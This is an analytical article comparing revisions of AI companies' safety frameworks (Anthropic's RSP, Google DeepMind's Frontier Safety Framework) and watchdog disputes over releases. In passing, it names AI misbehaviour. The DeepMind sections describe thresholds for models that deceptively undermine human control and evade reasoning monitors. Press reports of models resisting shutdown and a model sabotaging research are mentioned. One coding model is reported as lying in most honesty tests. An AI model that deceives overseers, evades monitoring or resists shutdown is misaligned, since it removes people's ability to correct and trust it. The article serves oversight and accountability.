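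The article also needed a correction about the public record. The journalist added that Anthropic did discuss the change in a PDF linked from its page of past versions, although the page itself did not highlight it. The removal is harder to trace than either account suggests:

- In October 2024, Anthropic removed the deadline without listing this among the notable changes.
- In March 2025, it recorded the removal in the changelog, with a reason, as though it had only just made the decision.
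- In its website entry for version 2.1, Anthropic mentions the new promise to reconsider the thresholds but leaves out the old promise that it replaced.

The word "quietly" therefore fits October better than it fits March, though a reader who relied on the website would have missed the removal both times.

One reader of the article questioned whether Anthropic had technically broken its promise. The company had called its use of ASL-3 safeguards "precautionary and provisional" and said it had not determined that the model had definitely passed the threshold. That might be a defence under a strict reading of the 2023 text. But the promise was meant to ensure that the next level was ready before anyone needed it, which is no less useful when the current level is uncertain.

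More broadly, the journalist complained that a commitment means little if the company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson disputed that Anthropic could change the policy "at any time", citing the roles of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The journalist doubted that the Trust was an effective check. TIME had reported that the Trust would appoint three of the company's five directors by November 2024, but in May 2025 Anthropic's website listed only four directors. Stein-Perlman wrote that he didn't "really care about" the article's critique, and gave no reason.

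### Version 2.2: a change to one footnote

The May revision changed a footnote to the ASL-3 security standard. Both versions of the standard list "internal employees" among the attackers who should not be able to steal a model's weights, and the footnote explains which employees Anthropic means.

| | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic will guard against | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
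| Who is out of scope | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| What "sophisticated" means | Not defined | Has persistent access to "systems that process model weights", or can request time-limited access |

The definition depends on access rather than skill, so a junior engineer who can request an hour on a machine that runs the model counts as sophisticated, while an expert hacker in the accounts department without that access counts as basic.

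If a criminal gang bribed that engineer to copy the weights, Anthropic had no clear reason to exclude the case under version 2.1, since no state was involved, although the word "most" left it some room. Under version 2.2, the case is out of scope. The new footnote also weakens the clause by excluding any employee who has no access and works for a foreign state, whereas the old one excluded such a person only if they were "highly sophisticated".

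The new wording is clearer in one way, because "most" had no definition, but the new definition depends on a phrase that Anthropic did not explain. The two categories also overlap, since an employee who has no access today but could request it tomorrow fits both.

Anthropic's summaries don't show how much the footnote changed. In the changelog and on its website, the company says it now excludes "sophisticated insiders", but it doesn't mention the definition or the change from "most" to "basic". Anyone who read only the summaries would probably think the term meant trained spies.

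The uncertainty about who counts as an insider later led to a dispute. A forum writer argued that Anthropic was failing to protect its weights from people at the companies that run its data centres. Someone from Anthropic answered that this threat was out of scope and cited the May revision. The critic thought it was a stretch to call another company's staff "insiders", and took the definition offered in that exchange to cover 2,000 to 3,000 people. The critic and others had assumed the policy meant 50 to 100.

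### Greenblatt's objections

Ryan Greenblatt had defended parts of the October 2024 security standard but was much less happy with this change. On 23 May, he wrote in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025) that Anthropic had "quietly weakened" its security requirements. He could not tell what share of employees had the relevant kind of access, but thought it could be a large share of the technical staff if this included everyone who can work with the weights other than through a secure, restricted interface.

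He argued that this would also weaken protection against outsiders. Anthropic still promised to be highly protected against organised cybercrime groups, but such groups often break in by taking over an employee's account. A company that cannot stop its own engineers from taking the weights will struggle to stop a criminal who has an engineer's password. This is probably his best argument, because the footnote would then undermine a promise Anthropic left in place a few lines above it.

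Greenblatt was also concerned about an internal check on the company's security. Employees can judge that security fairly easily by asking themselves how they would steal the weights, but if the standard no longer covers employees, they have less basis for complaining when they find that theft would be easy.

Anthropic defended the change by arguing that insider theft adds little to the dangers that ASL-3 addresses. For weapons, it worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and it thought they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak (one that works on nearly any question) than through theft. It argued that the few employees who might be capable of theft would not change the risk much. For automated research, it worried mainly about a model sabotaging the company from within, which doesn't require anyone to steal it.

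Greenblatt answered both parts. He argued that someone might steal a model for its commercial value, after which copies could spread widely and people could find better ways to draw out its dangerous abilities. He also argued that a model able to do a junior researcher's job could help a careless or hostile developer speed up its own work. He guessed that a model just above that threshold would make AI research about 1.5 times as fast. As he read the policy, Anthropic might not require ASL-4 security until a model made research about five times as fast, so ASL-3 security would have to be sufficient for all models between those two levels.

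Greenblatt was "somewhat sympathetic" to Anthropic's view on weapons, and the company's reasoning there holds up reasonably well for an early ASL-3 model. He thought the lower threshold for automated research should probably trigger ASL-4 security, and on this his argument is better than Anthropic's. Anthropic names one danger that doesn't depend on theft, but that doesn't reduce the dangers that do.

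When another forum user asked why a company that invests so much in safety would resist better security, Greenblatt said that strong security is expensive. It could mean, for example, that a second, randomly chosen person inspects every command before a researcher does anything unusual with the weights, or that the office has no internet connection.

Anthropic did put some protection against insiders in place. Its report on its ASL-3 safeguards lists limits on how much data can leave its network and systems that require two people to authorise an action, both of which make theft harder for a lone employee. *Activating ASL3 Protections* said that the company would keep improving its "mitigations against more sophisticated insider threats". Anthropic's security may therefore have been better than the footnote required, but outsiders could not check this, and the company was promising less than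 before. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a review of the 2026 rewrite, the third version requires protection against insiders again.

### Eight days before the release

Greenblatt suspected from the timing that Anthropic's security measures met the new standard but not the old one, since otherwise the company would have had little reason to change the text that week. If so, Anthropic might have been in breach of its policy before 14 May, because it had to apply ASL-3 security as soon as it could not rule out that a model needed it.

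Greenblatt did not claim to have proved this, and he listed several innocent explanations. Anthropic might have used temporary measures that met the old standard but were too burdensome to keep. A late security assessment might have found a problem, which the company then contained until it had revised the policy. Anthropic might have decided only after 14 May that the model needed ASL-3, though he hoped not, because that would have left at most eight days before the release.

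The public documents don't settle the question. In the changelog, Anthropic explained why it considered the risk low, but not why it made the change when it did. It did publish a redline and its reasons, which Greenblatt praised, so the word "quietly" is again a little unfair. Greenblatt's main conclusion was that outsiders had to trust the company too much. He did not think slightly lower security for Claude Opus 4 was a big deal in itself, and he considered other companies' security commitments worse.

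Another, more cynical forum user had always assumed that a company would rewrite its safety policy if the policy got in the way of a release, and thought the May revision seemed to confirm this. Greenblatt replied that Anthropic's employees do not see the policy as public relations, but he mostly agreed that it was toothless. He expected the leadership to do what it thought best, editing the text in ways it could defend if necessary.

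### The Midas Project's critique

In July 2025, the Midas Project published a critique of Anthropic's policy by Jack Kelly, who accused the company of setting its thresholds too high, making changes late and using unclear language. Only the accusation of late changes relies on comparing versions. Version 2.2 is good evidence for it, but to see this a reader needs the old footnote, the new footnote and the release date of Claude Opus 4.

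Kelly could be right that Anthropic's thresholds were too high without Anthropic having backpedalled. Readers can judge how high the thresholds are from a single version, and Greenblatt also considered the upper research threshold extremely high. Judging whether Anthropic had raised its thresholds requires comparing versions, and in the spring of 2025 it mostly had not. It added one for state weapons programmes and split another.

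The same applies to unclear language. The phrase "systems that process model weights" is unclear regardless of the wording it replaced, and comparing the versions shows only that Anthropic replaced one imprecise standard with another.

*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, published later by the Midas Project, describes an industry-wide pattern in which commitments "seem to give way" when they conflict with releasing a model. The timing of version 2.2 fits that pattern, but it is also consistent with the innocent explanations on Greenblatt's list.

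### Why counting changes misleads

The number of items in a changelog entry is a poor measure of a revision's importance. The entry for the October 2024 rewrite has eleven headed items, the entry for version 2.1 has two, and the entry for version 2.2 has one. One of the eleven was a new definition of the term "ASL", which mattered mainly to people who had to read the document. The single item for version 2.2, in May 2025, reduced the security that Anthropic needed for a model it was about to release. The journalist who had written about the dropped promise seems to have considered the security change the more significant retreat.

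A better test is which situations the company may now handle differently, and how soon they could arise. The case of the bribed engineer is one, and it could have arisen the same week. A model that transforms a state's weapons programme was probably further off, so the new threshold for it made less immediate difference.

Small revisions can also add up. In March 2025, Anthropic decided that a model able to replace a junior researcher would need ASL-3 security, after earlier expecting it to need more. Six weeks later, it changed ASL-3 to no longer cover threats from employees with access to the weights. Someone who compared only versions 2.1 and 2.2 would see the second change but not the full drop in required protection for that model since October.

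## Google DeepMind's framework revisions, 2025 to 2026

Google DeepMind published the second version of its framework in February 2025, the third in September 2025 and version 3.1 in April 2026. Its web page *The Frontier Safety Framework* still listed version 3.1 as the newest on 29 July 2026. Outside readers seem to have examined these revisions much less closely than Anthropic's and OpenAI's. A reviewer on LessWrong examined version 2 in detail, version 3 got mostly press coverage, and a member of GovAI's team reviewed version 3.1.

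The company calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels". The table shows how the main clauses changed.

| Clause | Version 1 (May 2024) | Version 2 (February 2025) | Version 3 (September 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When to test | Aim: every 6x in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress | "Regularly" | For a new model's first external release, then for versions with meaningful new abilities or performance gains | Same, but for later versions only if the gain could also undermine the case for accepting the risk |
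| Recommended security | Five levels, not tied to thresholds | Level 2 for weapons and cyber; 3 and 4 for AI research | Same, with level 2 for manipulation | Level "2+" for weapons, cyber and manipulation; 3 and 4 for AI research |
| Deceptive models | Left for future work | Two thresholds | Two thresholds, "illustrative only" | One lower-tier threshold |
| Manipulation | None | None | Exploratory threshold | Exploratory threshold |
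| Use that needs an approved safety case | Not tied to thresholds | General public release | Any external release; large-scale internal use at the AI research thresholds | Any external release; high-risk internal use at the AI research thresholds |
| If safeguards aren't ready | "Would" pause or take other steps | "May" pause | No pause clause | No pause clause |
| Other developers | Not mentioned | Adoption of the framework "may depend" on them | Their safeguards count in release decisions | Same as version 3 |

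### A first version without commitments

Google DeepMind set seven thresholds in the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, covering autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. It also described levels of security and protection against misuse, but didn't say which levels a model needed at each threshold. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious*, complained that the company often used the word "aim" but never used "commit". He thought the text wasn't precise enough to commit to, because it didn't connect test results to particular safeguards.

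Someone from Google DeepMind replied that the company preferred to try the framework out for a while and fix any problems, because the science was at an early stage. *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* (Mowshowitz, June 2024) called persuasion the "obviously missing category". The company had already tested its Gemini 1.5 model for persuasion, and Mowshowitz presumed it would fix the omission.

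### February 2025: security levels and deceptive models

The second version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) partly answered Stein-Perlman's complaint. The company now recommended a security level for each misuse threshold, on a RAND scale whose higher levels protect against more capable attackers. It recommended level 2 for the weapons and cyber thresholds, level 3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI progress, and level 4 for one that can fully automate AI research. It also promised not to make a model that had reached any threshold generally available until a governance body had approved a safety case. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) explains that the company believed every critical capability deserved this process.

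The company also added a section on deceptive alignment, which it defined as AI systems deliberately undermining human control. A model reaches the first threshold if it understands its situation well enough, and is stealthy enough, that the company can't rule out that it will undermine human control without extra safeguards. The safeguard at this threshold was an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. At the second threshold the monitor is no longer enough, and the company said it was still researching what to do in that case. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* also highlighted the measures on deceptive models.

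The LessWrong reviewer called the revision a definite step forward, mainly for its section on deception, its link between thresholds and safeguards, and its first rules on governance and disclosure. The reviewer accepted that the company had no answer for the second deception threshold, as long as it stopped there until it found one, but version 2 does not include a promise to do so.

The reviewer counted the loss of the testing interval as a step back. The reviewer conceded that a fixed rule will sometimes be foolish, but argued that outsiders didn't trust the companies enough to do without one. Like Anthropic's "routinely", "regularly" is too vague for anyone to say when the company has broken the commitment.

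The reviewer liked the new threshold for AI research, which requires a doubling of overall AI progress instead of a tripling of algorithmic progress, but feared that the weapons and cyber thresholds had become higher. The texts partly support this concern for weapons. The company extended the category from biology to include chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but deleted a threshold for models that help experts develop novel biological threats. The remaining threshold covers help for a "low-resourced actor".

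The reviewer also wanted level 3 security at every threshold, and thought level 2 should be the minimum for any model worth releasing. The company said it chose level 2 for cybersecurity because defences might improve along with attacks, but the reviewer didn't accept this. Another objection was that the company had removed autonomy as a category. The company explained in a footnote that the section on deceptive models now covered most of the advanced risk. The reviewer would at least have continued testing for autonomy.

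### One sentence, two readings

In the introduction to version 2, the company wrote that its safeguards would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. It added that its adoption of the framework "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

The LessWrong reviewer praised the general message, arguing that safety at the frontier needs everyone's cooperation because a company that protects its own models is still in danger from someone else's. A commenter on the review read the same passage as an escape clause. Sixteen companies had promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish frameworks like this one, and the commenter couldn't remember any wording there that let a company abandon its promises if others did worse. The commenter wanted the company to label such a policy as non-binding.

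The reviewer was responding to the argument for cooperation, and the commenter to the condition attached to it. The commenter's reading of the clause is better. The company could have urged the whole industry to act without making its own adoption conditional, and it didn't specify how many others had to join or who would judge whether their protocols were similar.

### September 2025: manipulation and misalignment

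The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation, filling a gap Mowshowitz had pointed out fifteen months earlier. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and severe harm could reasonably result. But the company treats manipulation as a form of misuse by people, so the threshold doesn't directly address Mowshowitz's main worry, that a model might manipulate its own overseers.

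Press coverage focused on what was new. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) led with models that block humans from switching them off, and SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025) led with manipulation. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reported that the company had expanded its approach to misalignment "beyond exploratory measures".

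The misalignment section in version 3 of Google DeepMind's framework has "Exploratory Approach" in its title. The company describes the section as "illustrative only", and the section sets no conditions for accepting the risk. In version 2, the company said that developers should write a safety case for each deceptive-alignment risk and test their monitoring against it. It left both instructions out of the new section.

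Google DeepMind now also reviews a safety case before large-scale internal use of a model that reaches an AI research threshold, as Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in the company's announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. The review must consider misalignment as well as misuse. This is an improvement for those models, but a deceptive model with no special ability in AI research gets less attention than it did under version 2.

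### Three changes in the text of version 3

Few people seem to have compared version 3 with earlier versions clause by clause. Studies from around this time often compared companies instead, as METR did for twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* criticises five frameworks as they stood, including Google DeepMind's second version. The following three comparisons are therefore based on the company's documents rather than on outside analysis.

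In version 1 of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that if a model reached its warning level before the safeguards were ready, it "would put on hold" deployment or development, or take other steps such as running more precise tests. In version 2, its response plan "may involve" a pause. In version 3, it deleted that sentence, leaving no statement about halting development. A model with inadequate security would fail the test for "further development", which implies a halt, but Google DeepMind can pass the model by judging its security adequate on other grounds. The company still can't release a model at a misuse or AI research threshold without an approved safety case, and it widened that rule from general public release to all external release.

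The second change is to the lower AI research threshold. In version 2, it applied to a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. In version 3, it applies to one that "has been used" to accelerate it substantially from "historical rates". The company removed both the figure and the dates, and a model that could cause the acceleration but hasn't yet done so no longer meets the threshold. Early-warning tests should still flag such a model, which reduces the effect of the change. The company also removed a figure from the cyber threshold, which had specified a tenfold reduction in the cost of a serious attack. Both definitions became vaguer on these points, although Flynn and colleagues wrote that the company had "sharpened" its definitions.

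The last change concerns other developers. The company deleted the sentence that had alarmed the LessWrong commenter, so it no longer makes its adoption of the whole framework depend on its rivals. It now considers rivals' models in individual release decisions, reasoning that its own release probably adds little risk if other public models are equally capable and have few safeguards. It also relaxed the conditions for lowering security. Version 2 allowed this if similar models were widely available and had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks, while version 3 requires only that similar public models have weaker security.

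The result is a marginal-risk clause, though Google DeepMind doesn't present it as an exception. It is narrower than Anthropic's 2024 clause in one way, because the rival model must already be public. But unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind doesn't have to announce publicly that it is lowering its safeguards for such a reason.

### April 2026: an earlier tier of thresholds

The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* had five binding thresholds, all for severe harm. Version 3.1 (2026) added two "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers weapons, and the other covers models with enough stealth and situational awareness to undermine human control. It also raised the security level for weapons, cyber and manipulation to "2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

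The GovAI team member compared this text with its predecessors in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* and called it a "meaningful improvement". The author liked the earlier tier, the stronger security and the clearer description of how the company manages risk. But the company doesn't explain how significant harm differs from severe harm, or which tests would show that a model has reached the stealth threshold, which the author considered arguably the most important of the new thresholds to get right. The author also criticised the limited role for outside experts and a governance section that doesn't specify who can block a release.

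The verdict on security is fair, but the new standard partly records existing practice. Stein-Perlman's critic from Google DeepMind had said in 2024 that Google already had an insider threat programme and advanced red-teaming, and both are among the measures that level 2+ "may include". Having these measures in writing is still useful, especially since Anthropic had narrowed its own protection against insiders a year earlier.

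Version 2 had a governance section that named three internal councils that might approve a response plan. Google DeepMind removed those names in version 3. In version 3.1, it restored a governance section, which the GovAI post lists as new, but this section doesn't name any councils or people.

The treatment of deceptive models has a similar problem. The stealth threshold is worded almost the same as the first deception threshold in versions 2 and 3, but the company must now carry out periodic risk assessments once a model reaches it, which is a stronger requirement than version 3 had. However, the company removed the second deception threshold, which covered models that can evade monitoring. According to the changelog, the company merged misalignment with AI research, but neither the changelog nor the GovAI post mentions the deletion. A model that can evade monitoring would still be above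 the stealth threshold, but the framework no longer has a separate threshold for the point at which the company's main safeguard stops working.

The clearer risk process also has a narrower trigger. Under version 3, a later version of a model needed a new risk assessment if its abilities had grown materially. Under version 3.1, the company must also believe that the growth could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Staff therefore have to make an initial judgement of the danger before deciding whether to assess it fully. However, the company tightened its conditions for accepting a dangerous model by deleting "for example", which had left room for unstated alternatives. The changelog describes both edits as "more detail".

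### Why this framework drew less attention

Stein-Perlman's objection that version 1 contained no promises suggests one explanation, since outside readers look for promises that a company has weakened or broken. Version 2 was firmer about release, but the company still presented its security levels as recommendations for the whole field. A critic can make a much simpler accusation when Anthropic withdraws a dated commitment than when Google DeepMind adjusts a recommendation. The pause clause shows that there was still something to find.

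Google DeepMind also made its changes harder to see. Version 2 listed the previous version and a corrected web link at the end, and explained a couple of deletions in footnotes. Version 3 listed only dates at the end. The company didn't include an itemised changelog until version 3.1, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI had included one in their second versions.

Publicity probably mattered less, since version 3 had its own announcement and several press reports but still seems to have attracted little close reading. Version 3.1 came without a press release, according to the GovAI post, although the company added two short paragraphs to its September announcement. Version 2 appeared in the same week as Meta's first framework, and the LessWrong reviewer covered the two together and directed much of the criticism at Meta.

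## The Midas Project's running log of policy changes

The Midas Project keeps an online dashboard called Watchtower, where it tracks "changes to and violations of" the safety policies of the major AI companies. It looks for promises that disappear from other web pages and old clauses that a company begins to interpret differently, both of which someone would miss by comparing frameworks only when a company releases a new version.

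The Midas Project is a non-profit that began in early 2024. It relies on donations, and most of its campaigners are unpaid volunteers. Its home page says that when it finds a company backtracking, it documents this and publicly presses for a correction, with help from employees, customers and allied groups. The group that keeps the log therefore also campaigns to change the companies in it.

### The Seoul Tracker

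At the Seoul summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised that by 10 February 2025 they would publish policies for evaluating severe risks. That day, Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's executive director, announced the group's Seoul Tracker, a scorecard that graded the companies on five components of the promise.

The Midas Project (2025) reported that ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled every component. Six companies got an F, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-. The group found vague and incomplete risk thresholds at every company, but credited several, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with addressing serious risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

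If ten companies fell short, the other six presumably met every component, but none got more than a B-. The grades must therefore reflect more than whether a company kept its word. Johnston wrote that he judged the quality of the commitments "as written" and, where he had evidence, as implemented. A company could lose marks for promising little or for breaking a good promise, and readers can't tell which from the letter grade alone.

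Johnston also told forum readers not to take the grades too seriously, calling them "one opinionated take". The press release nine days later did not include this warning, and its headline was that AI companies "Fell Short on Safety Promises". The count of ten supports that headline better than the grades do, because checking whether a company has published something is easier than judging how good it is.

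The results disappointed Johnston. He thought many supporters of safety frameworks expected companies to compete on safety, or hoped governments would later turn the best practices into law. He saw little urgency behind the competition and thought the policies differed mostly in how vague they could be while claiming to manage risks.

He planned to update the tracker as companies changed their policies. A log could record an edit as small as Anthropic's rewritten footnote on insiders from that May, which a letter grade would probably not show.

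### How Watchtower works

The Midas Project gave a fairly detailed account of Watchtower in its 2026 newsletter article on the companies' safety commitments. The article summarised five cases, two involving Anthropic and one each involving OpenAI, Google and xAI, and linked each to a full analysis on the dashboard. The summaries generally describe what the company promised and what it did, and most include the company's explanation.

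The group doesn't explain in this article or on its home page how it spots edits or which web pages it checks. It also doesn't mention severity ratings or direction labels. The article is about companies' failures and sorts them under three headings: "Evading the rules", "Ignoring the rules" and "Changing the rules". A clause that became stronger wouldn't fit under any of these, so the article is a poor guide to how often the log records improvements.

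The group relies on more than documents. In the Google case, it asked the company whether it had published new risk evaluations, asked again after the first reply, and reported both answers, which a comparison of texts would not have provided.

### Changes outside the frameworks

In early 2025 the group noticed that Anthropic had removed from its website several commitments it made in July 2023, when it and other companies agreed to voluntary measures suggested by the Biden administration. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*, the deleted text included pledges to share information with industry and government on managing AI risks, and to research bias and discrimination. Anthropic appears to have given no notice of the deletion. It did not remove its commitments on AI-generated sexual abuse images.

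People of Color in Tech (2025) reported that the page, now called "Transparency Hub", was previously titled "Tracking Voluntary Commitments". Both outlets relied on The Midas Project for the discovery, so they don't independently confirm it. But Anthropic's response, as People of Color in Tech later reported it, addressed what the deletion meant. Jack Clark, a co-founder, said the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments.

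If Clark was right, Anthropic had changed only its website and its promises were "no different", although outsiders had lost a convenient place to find them. The edit was still worth recording, because a promise is easier to forget once the company stops displaying it. Anthropic's framework changelogs would not have included the edit, since they cover only the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

Watchtower also covers the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published shortly before California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires developers of the most powerful models to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. Anthropic could have used the RSP for this purpose, but it wrote a separate document for SB 53 and other regulations and kept the RSP as its "voluntary safety policy".

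The Midas Project objected that the new document was much thinner than the RSP and defined tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Anthropic now had one policy with detailed promises that weren't legally binding and another that was legally binding but vague. A forum user also complained that Anthropic had made the compliance document hard to download or copy. This makes it harder to compare with later versions.

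Anthropic gave a reasonable explanation for having two documents. It wanted the RSP to describe what it considered best practice, even where that exceeded or differed from the law. A company that could be fined for breaking any promise in its most ambitious policy would probably write a less ambitious one. The compliance framework is also broader than the RSP of the time in at least one respect, because its tiered system includes cyberattacks, for which the RSP had no threshold.

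The separation weakens another of Anthropic's claims. In its announcement, the company said that the law would keep developers from quietly abandoning "these commitments" as competition grew. The law covers what a company puts into its legal framework, so it didn't protect promises that Anthropic made only in the RSP. About two months later, Anthropic released the third version of the RSP, which The Midas Project criticised for dropping the promise to pause.

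The group is less convincing about Anthropic's motives. It wrote that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance because the company had designed the document to be easy to comply with. The absence of binding safeguards would make compliance easy, but it doesn't show why Anthropic left them out.

### Changes and violations

Watchtower records changes and violations in one log, but they require different evidence. A reader can confirm that a company changed a promise by comparing the earlier and later texts, while confirming a violation requires the text in force at the time and evidence of what the company did. The difference also matters legally under SB 53, because a company has to follow its published framework but can still weaken it. The Midas Project considers companies' ability to weaken their frameworks a gap in the law, along with the lack of independent checks and a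 maximum penalty of only $1 million per violation.

The third version of the RSP was simply a policy change, whereas xAI changed its policy and then apparently violated it. In February 2025, xAI published a draft framework made up largely of placeholders. In August, six months after the Seoul deadline, it replaced the draft with a fuller text that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time on the test.

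xAI answered that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. The Midas Project replied that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with models that carry out tasks on their own. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, also found that the release violated the policy. A direction label would say that xAI's framework had become stronger, since a numerical limit is stricter than a placeholder, and would leave out what happened a week later.

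In the article's next example, the group reports that a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, had an "honesty rate" of 49%, just below the threshold. The threshold concerns how often a model lies, so the group presumably meant a dishonesty rate of 49%, which would narrowly comply.

### When the text stays the same

The OpenAI and Google cases are harder to classify. Neither company had changed the relevant clause, but each defended a release with an interpretation of that clause that the group disputed.

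In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it classified as High in cybersecurity. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, that level seemed to call for safeguards against a misaligned model. OpenAI said in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but much later acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards applied only if a model also showed long-range autonomy.

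The Midas Project disagreed, as did Mowshowitz and Adler, who both found the clause clear. Fortune reported the allegation that OpenAI had broken SB 53, which could expose the company to fines and provide the first test of the law. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53."

OpenAI's claim of ambiguity has some support from a critic, Stein-Perlman, who was unsure about the same point when the framework came out in April 2025, ten months before the company had a reason to argue about it. But OpenAI also said it had no robust way to test for long-range autonomy, so on its reading the safeguards depend on an ability it can't reliably measure. Even if the text permits that reading, it would make the clause much less useful, and OpenAI could have clarified the wording before the release.

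The dispute with Google began on 12 February 2026, when the company released an upgrade to Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The upgraded version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework called for a new risk assessment when an updated model had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.

A Google spokesperson told The Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the earlier evaluations therefore applied. Google had published the results for that model in November in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). When the group asked again, the company said that it had carried out additional evaluations and that these confirmed Deep Think was safe to launch.

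A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project took this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on an entirely new model. If so, people had apparently used an unannounced model for seven days while Google pointed to its predecessor's evaluation. *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (Swagath, 2026) described the upgraded Deep Think as the "technical foundation" for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This supports a close connection between the two but doesn't establish which model Deep Think was running on.

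Whether Google kept the same underlying model may matter less than either side implied, because a large enough gain in performance should lead to a new assessment either way. The benchmark figures don't quite establish how large the gain was, since the group compared the new Deep Think with the standard Gemini 3 Pro instead of the previous Deep Think. Google's second answer, that it evaluated the upgrade fully, is its better defence. If it did, it may have met the requirement, but outsiders had only Google's word for this.

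Two months later, in version 3.1, Google DeepMind added the condition that the gain could also undermine the case for accepting the risk. That wording would make the Deep Think release easier for Google to defend. Nothing shows that the dispute led to the edit, but the dispute helps show what the new condition would allow.

### One group finds the cases and judges them

Watchtower's main advantage is speed. The group noticed Anthropic's deletion within about a week, and the press had reported its allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex by 10 February, the same month the model was released. Watchtower was still covering new cases in 2026, after Stein-Perlman's newsletter had apparently stopped. Asking a company about a change promptly can also get an answer while people are still paying attention, as happened with Google.

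The log's weakness is that one organisation chooses the cases, investigates them and decides what they mean. As with Stein-Perlman's blog posts, the lack of an entry doesn't show that a clause stayed the same. Counting entries would also be misleading, because a company that publishes detailed promises has more to weaken than one that publishes placeholders, and it gives critics more text to check.

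The group is not a neutral party either. *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics (with Tyler Johnston)*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode, covers Johnston's use of watchdog tactics from the animal rights movement and OpenAI's subpoena of the group. The Midas Project has also compiled the OpenAI Files, a collection of concerns about the company's governance and leadership. Readers therefore have reason to check its harsher interpretations of OpenAI's conduct, though this history doesn't affect whether its quotations are accurate.

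The Midas Project similarly argues that the companies should not write the standards by which others judge them. It points to financial accounting, where an independent board writes the rules and a government regulator oversees the board. It also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark under which the government would set the goals and license competing private bodies to develop the technical methods. The group acknowledges the opposing view of Dean Ball, who thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards.

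The Midas Project could adopt a modest version of this separation in Watchtower without waiting for a new institution. It could log every edit to a fixed list of pages, including improvements, and ask someone else to judge whether each edit strengthens or weakens the policy. Readers could then see which changes the group had chosen not to criticise.

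## February 2026: readings of Anthropic's third policy

Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. It removed its promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and turned its most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to start publishing regular reports on the risks of its models and a list of safety goals.

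In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post on GovAI's research blog, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund wrote that their first reaction was "rather negative" but that they saw the policy more positively after closer reading. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, was excited about it. The Midas Project criticised the company for dropping the promise to pause, and a forum commenter called the change a broken promise. These readers disagree more about how much Anthropic had promised before than about what it may do now.

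### What Anthropic changed

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

| Clause | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause commitment | No training or deployment of potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Tiers above ASL-3 | ASL-4 expected at the upper thresholds, but not yet defined | None; "ASL" describes only existing safeguards |
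| Security against states | Required at the upper AI research threshold, expected for state weapons programmes | Recommended for the industry |
| AI research | Two thresholds | One threshold, close to the old upper one |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological, divided into novel and non-novel |
| Cyber operations | Under ongoing assessment, with no threshold | Not mentioned |
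| Sabotage by a model | Covered in a written case at the lower AI research threshold | Separate threshold |
| Public reporting | Summaries of test and safeguard reports when a model is deployed | Risk Report every three to six months, plus a Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| Outside review | Yearly check of procedures | Same, plus review of some Risk Reports |

Version 3.0 has four capability thresholds, and for each one Anthropic gives its own plan and its recommendations for all leading developers. The recommendations are meant to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low" if everyone follows them, but Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

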